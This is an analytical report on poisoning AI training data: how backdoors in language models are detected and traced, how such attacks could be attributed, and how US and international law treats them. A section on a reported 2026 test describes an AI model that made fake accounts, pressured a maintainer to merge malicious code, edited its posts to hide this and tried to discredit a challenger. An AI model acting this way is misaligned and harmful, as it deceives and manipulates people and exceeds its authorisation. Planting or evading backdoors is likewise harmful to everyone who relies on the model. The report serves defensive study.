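One TrojAI experiment suggests that attackers could avoid detection by accepting a less reliable backdoor. In a test on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, four detectors ranked every poisoned model as more suspicious than every clean one. When evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. An earlier test on question-answering models showed only a small drop in detection performance, so the problem may not be general.

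TrojAI did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are far larger. It also did not solve the problem of removing backdoors. Developers can weaken a backdoor, but they can't be sure they have removed it without damaging the model.

Microsoft researchers have since published a scanner that needs less prior knowledge, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and collects the model's output under 510 different settings. It then searches the output for recurring strings and tests whether any of them produces signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable answers. Finally, it checks whether the ten most suspicious strings change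 the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. The final check used a separate measure for each kind of harm, such as a program that counts security flaws in code. A defender who does not know what the backdoor does would need measures for many kinds of harm.

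All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers used only two triggers, both fixed strings of text. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only over the internet. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, calls the scanner a significant result but warns that it may miss triggers that depend on context. One example would be the file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested, which also responded to paths that were not in the training data.

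Other researchers have tested triggers based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested the scanner's basic idea but not the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover meaning-based triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

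It may be easier to detect a backdoor when it activates than to find its trigger in advance. "Compositional Threat Analysis" cites an experiment in which a simple detector used a model's internal activity to predict with very high accuracy when the model was about to misbehave, without needing information about the trigger. The detector might not work on a different family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker had trained to evade it.

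### Official advice in the West and in China

Governments have started to warn different audiences about poisoned data. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners issued guidance for organisations that build or run AI systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) lists the partners as two other US agencies, including the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guidance.

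According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, the guidance covers the data supply chain, deliberate poisoning and data drift, and sets out ten steps. Data drift is the gradual change in real-world data that makes a model less accurate, with no attacker involved. The main recommendations are signed revisions and provenance records, which protect best against intruders and careless suppliers and less well against a supplier who signs bad labels.

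In August 2025, China's Ministry of State Security, which handles both intelligence and counter-espionage, warned the public on the messaging service WeChat that false information, invented stories and biased views were contaminating the data used for AI (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). This covers much more than data poisoning, since most false or biased text on the web was not written to corrupt a model. A later warning, reported in Global Times' *China's state security authorities warn of AI-enabled data poisoning risks* (2026), was specifically about poisoning.

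The ministry has also warned about services that give people in China access to American models such as Claude and GPT, which their makers don't officially support there. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that the ministry's concerns included leaked data and illegal transfers abroad. The operator of such a service could also change the answers it sells, which is a risk for anyone who trains a model on them.

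These warnings are weak evidence that anyone has attacked Chinese models. Jamestown Foundation's *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* describes the ministry's online campaigns as partly an effort to make citizens suspicious of foreigners. *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents from the same month as the ministry's warning about poisoning, describes a hidden industry that plants false data in Chinese models, with foreign interference adding to the danger. But the entry is an AI-written summary that names no foreign state. The warnings also don't show how well Chinese laboratories protect their data, since a public notice is unlikely to describe a military project's defences.

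### Testing the defences without warning

The best way to compare the routes would be a blind test, in which authorised teams try each one against a real developer's defences. TrojAI is a partial precedent. Its evaluators kept their test models secret and ran each team's detector on them, so no team could tune its detector to those models. But the programme tested detectors on finished models, and didn't try to get poisoned data past a company's staff and filters.

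Banerjee and Aarne propose two exercises. In one, teams from the US intelligence community would try to break into AI companies' systems. In the other, private security firms would start with access and try to corrupt a model. The exercises would start with one or two volunteer companies. The security firms would work on isolated copies of the training system, because poisoning a real one could waste millions of dollars. They would begin with full knowledge of the defences as well as access, and lose some of these advantages in each round, which would show how much protection is enough.

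This plan would test the two halves of an intrusion separately, so neither exercise would reveal whether a team that broke in easily might then alter the wrong folder. Banerjee and Aarne are also unsure how to test poisoning of public data, because the effect may disappear in later training. A fuller test would give three teams the same goal, such as planting the backdoor for vans with yellow racks. One would work through employees who had agreed to take part, one would post material on simulated public sites, and one would break in. The staff who check the data would know that a test might happen that year, but not when or by which route.

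Some rounds should contain no attack, since a company that treats every odd batch as sabotage would otherwise get a perfect score. The organisers would record how often the company stopped the data before training, how often it found the backdoor before release, how long this took and how many honest workers it accused. They would need many rounds, because a company that caught all ten attempts by one route could still have a true detection rate as low as 74%.

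Senior managers would have to give permission first, which the Minnesota researchers did not get from the Linux developers. Even then, the test would be less realistic for insiders than for the other routes. Volunteers know they won't go to prison, so it would show whether the company's controls can stop a dishonest employee, but not how many employees a foreign state could recruit.

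## Who can be identified after each kind of attack

The threat of prison deters an insider only if someone can work out who corrupted the data. Conti thinks investigators rarely could, calling poisoning by a well-placed person "nearly impossible to attribute" and recommending it where hacking would be too easy to trace. But attribution means finding out both who did it and for whom, and investigators can find out one without the other.

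Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, reject the common view that investigators either solve a case or don't. They describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, covering everything from the technical details of an attack to the politics behind it. For poisoned data, the work divides into five questions:

1. Was the fault deliberate?
2. Which data caused it?
3. Which account supplied that data?
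4. Which person used the account?
5. Did a state direct that person and, if so, which one?

Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow as investigators move from technical questions to political ones. They also point out that victims spend on an investigation roughly in proportion to the damage, and may stop investigating if they see none.

### Mistake or sabotage

Finding the batch of data that damaged a model doesn't show that its author meant harm, because training data can do harm without anyone intending it. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples, chosen because they changed the model in much the same way as harmful ones would. Attempts to get dangerous answers out of the model then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning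 on 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists and maths questions.

The pattern of errors can help investigators distinguish sabotage from honest mistakes. Suppose a contractor normally mislabels 2% of photographs, and investigators check the 50 vans with yellow roof racks in the contractor's work. Carelessness would produce about one error. If 48 are wrong, carelessness is not a plausible explanation, but the contractor might have misunderstood the instructions, for example if they included a picture of a minibus with a yellow rack. Investigators could check whether other contractors with the same instructions made the same mistake, and whether this contractor used to label such vans correctly.

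### From a wrong answer back to the data

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first tool for tracing a model's mistake back to the poisoned examples that caused it. The tool starts from one wrong answer, such as a photograph of a van that the model called a minibus. It groups the training examples by how they affect the model's parameters, then makes the model "unlearn" one group and checks whether the mistake remains. If it does, the tool rules out that group and divides up the rest.

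In tests on image recognition and malware detection, at least 98.4% of the examples the tool flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. At those rates, it would find 968 of the city's 1,000 mislabelled photographs of vans and wrongly flag about 16 other photographs.

The tool can also help show whether the data was poisoned at all. Ordinary mistakes depend on the training data as a whole, so removing any large part of it tends to change them. Shan and colleagues tried the tool on more than 2,000 mistakes that had other causes, and it never flagged one as poisoning. Presumably, though, it could not distinguish a batch of honest but consistent labelling errors from a deliberate attack.

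Researchers have since extended tracing to language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test in which 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples contained a trigger. Methods based on gradients, the changes each example would make to a model's parameters, did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were very similar. A method that used the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

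CodeTracer, a tool that Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) present in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, needs only the fine-tuning data and a user's report of a bad code suggestion. It doesn't need gradients from training, which companies seldom keep. A language model first describes the security flaw in the suggestion. The tool then searches the data for similar code, and the model checks whether each of the 500 closest matches contains the same flaw. CodeTracer missed no more than 3% of the poisoned examples in any of the main tests, while the method from "Poison Forensics" missed between 17% and 89%. Each trace cost about 33 cents.

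CodeTracer's false alarms matter more than its error rates suggest. In one test it wrongly flagged 40 of 80,000 clean examples, which Gao and colleagues round to a false positive rate of zero. But that test had only 20 poisoned examples, so about two-thirds of the flagged examples were clean. Some may have come from honest programmers who had made the same security mistake, since the tool detects the flaw, not the intent. These false alarms are acceptable when cleaning a dataset, but a company that accused everyone who wrote a flagged example would mostly accuse the wrong people.

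Tracing is even less certain when the harmful behaviour looks nothing like the data that caused it. Reddy and colleagues studied two models that had learned from insecure code and then began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They scored each training example by how closely its gradient matched those of the harmful answers. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in one model, but only 60.4% of the time in the other, where guessing would give 50%. The method can process nearly a million examples in about an hour on eight processors. However, these results couldn't support an accusation against whoever wrote any one example.

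### The records that tracing requires

Banerjee and Aarne write that poisoning leaves "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". That is fair for the model alone, but tracing tools also use the training data. Shan and colleagues' tool needs the exact dataset, the model, the training process, and the input and output from at least one failure. If a company has overwritten the dataset with a newer version, the tool has nothing to search. It also can't trace a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

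Even a perfect trace identifies only a set of files. To link those files to an account, the developer needs a provenance record that nobody could have altered. Shan and colleagues say that without one, nobody can assign blame.

The connection is more direct in federated learning, where many organisations train a shared model by each training on its own data and sending in only the resulting changes to the model. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to trace a wrong answer back to the participants who caused it. Gao and colleagues note that such methods usually require the organiser to have stored every participant's changes. These methods also identify only the participant, who may be the victim of a break-in.

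Hershkovitz calls forensic attribution "immature and costly". The cost is falling, at least for finding the data, but investigators can't use any of these tools to answer the last two questions, which are about people and governments.

### SolarWinds and the traces of an intrusion

If an intruder used a stolen password, provenance records will lead investigators to an innocent employee, so they will need other evidence. Rid and Buchanan describe several kinds. Hackers reuse tools, and researchers linked the spying program Duqu to the makers of Stuxnet because Duqu and Stuxnet shared unusual code. Hackers also reuse servers and keep regular working hours. According to a US indictment of five Chinese military officers, they switched off their control systems at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time.

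Such evidence can lead a government to name the agency it holds responsible, as happened after the SolarWinds attack. In 2019 hackers broke into SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. Whenever the company built a new version of Orion, the hackers' malware replaced one of the files with an altered copy. The official updates therefore contained a backdoor, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered the backdoor while investigating a breach of its own network. Four months later the US government formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

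The public technical evidence was less specific. The security company Kaspersky found similarities between the SolarWinds malware and a tool used by Turla, a group that Western governments link to a different Russian agency, the FSB. Kaspersky warned that the malware's developers might have copied the features to mislead investigators. The US government said it had high confidence that the SVR was responsible but did not publish the intelligence behind that conclusion.

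It also didn't name the individual hackers. So investigators can sometimes identify a state without knowing which person used the account. Rid and Buchanan say the ultimate aim is to identify an organisation or government, though individuals can provide a useful link. In one case they describe, a researcher started from the hacker name "cpyy", found the man's real name in registration data, and used his online photographs to identify a Chinese military headquarters in Shanghai.

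An intruder who poisons data might leave fewer traces than the SolarWinds hackers did. Their malware ran on customers' networks for months and contacted outside servers, while someone could change 600 labels in a single login. The victim might not notice until a model misbehaves a year later, when the login records may no longer exist. Conti may be right that hackers can often be identified, but that judgement comes largely from spying and destructive attacks, which usually involve more activity on the victim's network.

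### What an insider leaves behind

An agent employed in a foreign laboratory has a contract, a bank account, a travel history and colleagues who remember them. If the developer can trace the bad data to the agent's account, identifying the agent is usually quick, although investigators must still rule out a stolen password. Building entry records or the contents of the agent's own computer may allow them to do so.

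Investigators can also question a suspected insider, offer a lighter sentence in return for information, or wait for someone to defect, but they can't do any of this with a hacker who has never left Russia.

Establishing whether anyone sent the agent is much harder. Bad labels look like carelessness, and if they were deliberate, a real grievance would explain them, as it might in the ByteDance case. Whoever sent the agent can pay through relatives or a consulting contract. Prosecutors have charged a named engineer over the recorder at OpenAI, for example, but have not charged him with working for a state.

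An insider who confesses fully may also name the wrong country, because recruiters sometimes lie about whom they work for. In 2012 the magazine *Foreign Policy* reported that officers of Israel's Mossad had posed as CIA officers to recruit members of Jundallah, a militant group that attacked targets in Iran. An Israeli official denied it. If the report is correct, those recruits could have sincerely blamed the United States.

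Conti's claim is therefore weak for the agent but stronger for the sponsor. A government considering such an operation might care only whether it could be identified as the sponsor, but the agent would have good reason to care about being identified.

### Jia Tan and xz Utils

The xz case is the best example of a trusted contributor whom nobody has identified. xz Utils is a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained it largely alone for more than a decade when, in late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements.

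In spring 2022, several people unknown to the project complained on its mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his mental health and that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. By early 2023, Jia Tan could approve changes and publish new versions. Many researchers believe the people who complained were false personas too, because they disappeared once Collin agreed to share control.

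In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor, most of whose code was disguised as test files. On certain Linux systems, the backdoor let anyone with the right secret key run commands over the internet. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to the backdoor and announced it on 29 March, before it had reached the stable versions of the main Linux distributions.

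Investigators knew almost immediately that the fault was deliberate, because nobody hides commands inside fake test files by accident. A mislabelled photograph would be much weaker evidence of intent. The project's public history showed just as quickly which files contained the fault and which account had added them.

Researchers could not trace the Jia Tan account to a person. Jia Tan connected through a service that hides a user's location, and researchers found almost no trace of the name outside this work. Most of the times recorded on Jia Tan's contributions were in China's time zone, but a few were in one that covers Eastern Europe, and Jia Tan worked through Chinese New Year and took Christmas off. Two researchers concluded that the Chinese setting was probably false. But the times come from the contributor's own computer, so whoever ran the account could have faked the exceptions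 too.

Several security experts suspected a state because the attack took patience and skill. Some suggested the Russian group behind the SolarWinds attack. More than two and a half years after Freund's discovery, no government seems to have publicly named a person or a state as responsible.

The Jia Tan case is the strongest support for Conti's claim, since Collin trusted Jia Tan with real control. But Collin never needed to meet Jia Tan, pay them or check a passport. An agent inside a military laboratory could not be known only by a name on a mailing list. The same method would be useful against an open dataset run by volunteers, where it would leave much the same evidence as any public contributor does.

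### An account with no person behind it

A false name usually hides a person, but in July 2026 an AI model created several false names by itself during a hacking exercise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had set the exercise for a number of models, given them internet access and switched off their makers' misuse filters.

According to AISI's incident report, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The model researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the challenger as Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, whom the model tried to discredit from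 a second account. The maintainer rejected the code.

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) says that the model's attempt lasted 34 hours. Jia Tan's took more than two years. The model's attempt shows that several accounts arguing on the same side can all be run by an AI model instead of by several people. Because it failed, it doesn't show that an AI system could earn the kind of trust that Jia Tan did.

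The incident also shows how a technically correct trace could lead to a false accusation. Mythos 5 had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. If investigators had traced the traffic anyway, they would have found a computer belonging to the British government and might reasonably have concluded that Britain was attacking the project, although nobody had told the model to deceive anyone.

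Even intent is hard to establish in this case. AISI (2026) returned to the incident in October to examine why the model had acted as it did. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes rerunning the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Investigators who could read everything the model wrote would still have trouble saying what it had believed.

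AISI could explain the incident because it had records of the model's activity and its security staff had noticed the Tor traffic, while outsiders had only the accounts. If attackers start using models this way, clues such as working hours and holidays will become less useful, and records kept by whoever runs the model will matter more.

### Four inferences at 80%

Each of the five questions depends on the answer to the one before it, so doubt accumulates. Suppose investigators know that someone poisoned the city's data deliberately, and are 80% sure they have found the right photographs. If those are the right photographs, they are 80% sure which account supplied them. If they have the right account, they are 80% sure who used it, and if they have the right person, they are 80% sure which state was responsible.

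| Conclusion | Chance that everything so far is right |
|---|---|
| These photographs caused the fault | 80% |
| This account supplied them | 64% |
| This person used the account | 51% |
| This state directed the person | 41% |

The whole account is more likely to be wrong than right, even though each step looks convincing. To be 80% sure of all four conclusions together, the investigators would need to be about 95% sure at each step.

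This calculation applies only if the investigators have to work through the chain. A recording of an intelligence officer ordering the attack would establish the state's role directly, even if nobody found the photographs. Rid and Buchanan therefore stress the value of combining different kinds of intelligence, and think states with capable agencies have an advantage over even the best private companies. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of break-ins at American government agencies and universities discovered in 1998. Investigators combined the digital evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial images of suspected buildings, and attributed the attacks to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

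### Private certainty and public proof

A government may keep evidence of that kind secret even when it finds it convincing, because publishing an intercepted call would reveal to the other side that its calls are being monitored. An intelligence agency may have identified Jia Tan long ago without disclosing it.

A government may also have political reasons for speaking or staying silent. In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) model this decision as depending on whether the victim can identify the attacker and has an effective way to punish them. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* warns that states' public accusations can be strategic and even deceitful, and says that successful attribution includes explaining the evidence to the public. The number of public accusations is therefore a poor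 measure of how often investigators identify attackers.

In Conti's proposal, the risk to the agent depends mainly on how much the other side's security service would need to know before acting. A Chinese counter-espionage officer who suspected an engineer could have the engineer detained and questioned on fairly thin evidence, without having to persuade a newspaper or an independent jury. An operation that looked impossible to attribute in public might still end with the agent in prison, and the sponsoring state might never learn how much the agent had said.

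Low standards of proof also put innocent people at risk. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran directed them. A company that finds bad labels from an employee with relatives in China could make a similar mistake by assuming that the Chinese government directed the employee.

### Deliberate misdirection

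Some attackers plant evidence against others. During the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the organisers' computers. Part of the program matched the work of a North Korean group so closely that some researchers blamed North Korea. Kaspersky then showed that this part didn't fit the rest of the program and that someone must have copied it in. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

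Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might construct a misleading failure so that a tracing tool blames an innocent data supplier. They think this would be difficult because the attacker would need access to the training data, but they still want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it. Gao and colleagues assume that users report bad code suggestions honestly, and acknowledge that fabricated reports could mislead CodeTracer.

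States can also hide behind people who have their own motives. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes how governments use sympathetic hackers as proxies to preserve deniability, and notes that outsiders can seldom tell whether a government supports such hackers or only approves of them. Similarly, investigators might correctly identify a volunteer who posts propaganda where AI companies will collect it, but still be unable to tell whether anyone had asked for the posts.

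A victim can make a false accusation too. Conti warns that if a poisoned military system killed civilians, its owner might try to shift the blame to the United States, especially if it had found signs of interference. A state could also blame the United States when its own engineers' mistakes caused a model to fail. The United States would struggle to prove its innocence, particularly if it had a known programme of poisoning other countries' data.

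### What would settle the comparison

The known cases don't show that any route is consistently the hardest to attribute.

| Case | Route | Has anyone publicly named the person? | Has anyone publicly named a state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16, built in 2005 | Intrusion | No | Only outside experts, who suspect the United States |
| Stuxnet courier, 2007 | Human-enabled | Yes, a newspaper after more than 16 years | Yes, reporters and experts, but the states have not confirmed it |
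| SolarWinds, discovered in 2020 | Intrusion | No | Yes, the US government blamed Russia after four months |
| xz Utils, discovered in 2024 | Human-enabled, through an online persona | No | Only outside experts, who disagree |
| Mythos 5's fake accounts, 2026 | Public source | A model ran the accounts | No state directed the attack |

None of these attackers poisoned training data, and the table leaves out undiscovered operations. Extending the blind test of defences would give a better comparison. One team would plant the same backdoor by each route. A second team would then receive the misbehaving model and whatever records the company normally keeps, and would have to answer all five questions and say how sure it was of each answer.

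Some rounds should contain an honest labelling mistake instead of an attack, and others should include planted evidence against an innocent employee. The organisers should also vary the delay before the investigation starts, because a team that can identify an intruder after a week may fail after a year. They should check whether conclusions that the team called 80% likely were right about 80% of the time.

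The exercise would provide little evidence on the fifth question. Its organisers could invent a sponsor and a chain of intermediaries, but they couldn't reproduce a real intelligence agency's secrecy. That evidence has to come from trials, defectors and opened archives. The courier in Operation Merlin described the delivery in Vienna to a jury about 15 years after it happened.

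## What law and strategy say to a state considering data poisoning

A government that expects to stay unidentified still has to decide whether poisoning a rival's data would be lawful and worth the risk. Conti argues that the United States could do it lawfully and should. Other lawyers who have examined data poisoning find no rule that bans it outright, but they disagree about whether the existing rules apply early enough to protect civilians.

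### Conti's argument from covert action

Title 50 of the US Code, the federal law on war and national defence, defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the American role hidden. Conti argues that corrupting a rival's military AI fits this definition, even in peacetime. The president would approve the operation in a written decision called a finding and notify Congress. An intelligence agency would lead, with technical help from the Defense Department, as in the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden.

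Conti also borrows three principles from the law of armed conflict. Distinction means aiming only at military targets, so an agency could poison a model that recognises military vehicles but should leave civilian systems alone. Proportionality forbids attacks that would do excessive civilian harm relative to the expected military advantage, which is why Conti wants narrow triggers. Necessity requires a concrete military advantage. Conti accepts that these principles don't bind intelligence operations in peacetime, but recommends following them as policy.

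Data poisoning does fit the definition, but the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* sets conditions that Conti doesn't discuss. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the operation and disclose any significant role for outsiders, such as the Dutch service that reportedly supplied the Stuxnet courier. The finding can't approve anything that has already happened or that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute. The section doesn't mention foreign law, so it wouldn't rule out an operation just because the agent had to break Chinese law.

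Conti says the procedure ensures "democratic accountability", but that accountability can be quite limited. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight congressional leaders, or tell Congress afterwards and explain the delay. The agencies must also report significant failures, which is hard when nobody can tell whether the poison worked.

Another provision, which matters most for public sources, forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. If the CIA filled websites with false text to corrupt Chinese models, American developers would probably collect some of it too. The ban depends on intent, so an accidental effect on Americans wouldn't violate it. But if planners expected American chatbots to repeat the text, their lawyers would have to explain why the planners didn't intend that result.

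### When the military needs no finding

The definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities, an exception Conti does not mention. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2022) describes these as operations under military command, in a current or expected conflict where the United States openly acknowledges its overall role, though the individual operation can still be secret.

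Since 2018 Congress has classified secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities, under the U.S. Code section *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. The president or the defense secretary must authorise them for an approved purpose, such as supporting a military plan made in anticipation of hostilities. The section covers operations outside war, including "preparation of the environment", a military term that Conti also applies to data poisoning.

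American law therefore treats the routes differently. If military hackers broke into a Chinese contractor's storage and changed 600 labels, the president might not have to sign a finding. The defense secretary would brief the congressional defense committees every quarter. A companion section, published by GovInfo, requires the secretary to send written notice within 48 hours for some operations, including those with a medium or high chance of unintended detection or collateral effects.

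If the CIA recruited one of the contractor's employees to change the same labels, the president would have to sign a finding first. The president might also have to sign one if the military did the recruiting. In a 1991 report on the covert action law, the Senate intelligence committee said the exception for routine military support does not cover secretly recruiting foreigners with access to the target country to help American forces.

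The boundary is unclear when an operation combines routes. The law on cyber operations also covers "associated preparatory actions", which might include recruiting someone to let the hackers in. Conti writes that data poisoning "falls squarely within" Title 50. That is true of a recruited agent working for the CIA, but military hackers could probably work under Title 10, which governs the armed forces.

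### What international law forbids in peacetime

A presidential finding doesn't make an operation lawful under international law. In *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a 2024 post on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen asked whether international law would allow the United States to corrupt the data behind China's AI development. They stressed that they weren't recommending it.

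The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force between states, with exceptions such as self-defence. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to count as force. They are less sure about the rule against intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. The answer depends on the result the attacker intends. Ruining a country's military AI until it abandons the programme might be coercive, but secretly making a drone less accurate may not be.

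Corn and Jensen conclude that international law has no rule against cyber sabotage as such, just as it has none against spying, and that a carefully designed operation could be lawful. Some governments would disagree. France and Germany, for example, hold that a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty without using force or coercion. The United Kingdom does not recognize a separate rule of this kind.

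Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, is more worried about a gap in the law of armed conflict. White argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that this law can deal with poisoning once a war has begun, but a state would normally corrupt the data years earlier, when the law doesn't apply. Even if the corrupted data causes harm in a later war, the law doesn't cover the earlier act.

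White also thinks poisoned data is more dangerous than ordinary sabotage. Contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel does quick and limited damage, while a corrupted dataset may end up in civilian systems and be impossible to clean fully.

White looks to the Martens Clause to fill the gap. Under this clause, from an 1899 treaty, "the principles of humanity" still protect people in cases that the treaties don't cover. White would ask whether the poisoner could foresee harm to civilians, whether the affected system is essential and whether the damage is reversible.

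White admits that the clause is usually thought to belong to the law of armed conflict and so not to apply in peacetime either. Even if it did apply, it would supply no precise rules. Conti already recommends that states voluntarily avoid civilian systems. The practical difference is that White wants a legal basis for criticising a state that doesn't avoid them.

White reports that Major Emily Bobenrieth, another US Army lawyer, found a legal gap. But Bobenrieth's 2025 post for Articles of War, *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict for AI-Enabled Cyber Operations*, comes close to the opposite conclusion. It describes an expert panel that concluded AI makes states' existing duties more complex without necessarily changing how the law applies. Bobenrieth writes, "For now, the question is not where the law is lacking." The panel discussed wartime cyber operations and treated data poisoning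 mainly as a danger that commanders should guard against.

Bobenrieth did identify a narrower gap in earlier work. Bobenrieth and Watts (2024), in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, call American guidance "thin and ambiguous" on wartime cyber operations that fall short of an attack. They describe a 2017 exercise in which a lawyer less than a year out of law school was the only legal adviser to a large headquarters for three weeks. Such a lawyer would find little official guidance on poisoned data. This gap is in American guidance during a war, while White is concerned about international law before one.

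### When poisoning becomes an attack

In wartime, both sides may deny responsibility for a poisoned weapon. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, considers which side counts as the attacker when one side causes the other's weapon to make a mistake. The attacker has to check that the targets are military, take precautions and hold back if the civilian harm would be excessive. If each side says the other was the attacker, there is a risk that neither will do any of this.

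Kwik's answer depends mostly on what the poisoner intended or could reasonably foresee. Applied to Conti's example of a poisoned drone, it gives these results:

| What the poisoned drone does | Is the poisoner the attacker? |
|---|---|
| Fires on its own side, as the poisoner intended | Yes |
| Fires on civilians, as the poisoner intended | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| Wastes shots on the wrong objects, whatever they are | Yes, if the poisoner could foresee the harm |
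| Makes more mistakes of every kind | Yes, if the poisoner could foresee the harm |
| Fails to recognise American vehicles and holds its fire | Usually no, though some lawyers might disagree |

Kwik's position is stricter on hackers than the *Oslo Manual* (2020), a non-binding guide written by experts. If a hacker foresees but doesn't intend that a weapon will hit civilians and soldiers alike, the manual leaves the attacker's duties with the weapon's owner. Kwik would assign them to the hacker, because the owner often can't detect the interference in time.

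Kwik thinks poisoning is less likely than some other methods to count as an attack, since months may pass before anyone uses the weapon, and the poisoner can't know where that will happen. A backdoor is the most likely to count, because the poisoner controls when the trigger appears.

So following Conti's advice to use narrow triggers to protect civilians makes the operation more likely to be legally an attack. If it is one, the principles that Conti would adopt voluntarily are binding. White's gap also shrinks, because a soldier who displays the trigger in battle is acting in wartime, even if an agent planted the backdoor ten years earlier. The gap remains for poison that needs no trigger and for harm that occurs before any war.

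Kwik uses "countermeasure" for anything that defeats an enemy's AI. In international law, the word means an otherwise unlawful act taken in response to another state's wrongdoing. Corn and Jensen think Chinese AI research is usually lawful, so sabotaging it could seldom be justified as a countermeasure in the legal sense.

States also disagree about whether data counts as an "object" under the law of armed conflict, as UNIDIR's *International Humanitarian Law Cyber Operations Divergent Interpretations* (2026) records. If it does, civilian datasets could have some of the protection civilian buildings have. Otherwise, a lawyer would have to look at the damage that results from using the poisoned model.

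### When a state is responsible for the person who did it

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out rules on whose conduct counts as a state's own in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Its articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them. The attribution rules don't determine whether the conduct was unlawful.

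| Who corrupts the data | When it counts as the state's act |
|---|---|
| An intelligence officer or military hacker | When acting in an official capacity, even against orders (Articles 4 and 7) |
| A company with legal authority to use government powers | When using those powers, even against orders (Articles 5 and 7) |
| A recruited engineer, ordinary contractor or criminal hacker | When acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8) |
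| A volunteer who supports the state | If the state later acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own (Article 11) |

Most of the people in Conti's proposal would fall under Article 8, and the leading case on this kind of control also involved the CIA. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for mines laid in Nicaragua's ports by people whom an American agency had paid or instructed. The United States had also financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels, but the court didn't hold it responsible for all their abuses, because American control didn't extend to the particular operations.

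By that standard, a state is responsible if it tells an engineer to mislabel a set of photographs, but not automatically if it pays hackers for other work and they poison a dataset on their own initiative. Tolerating hackers doesn't by itself make a state responsible for what they do, though the state may have a separate duty to stop them from harming other countries.

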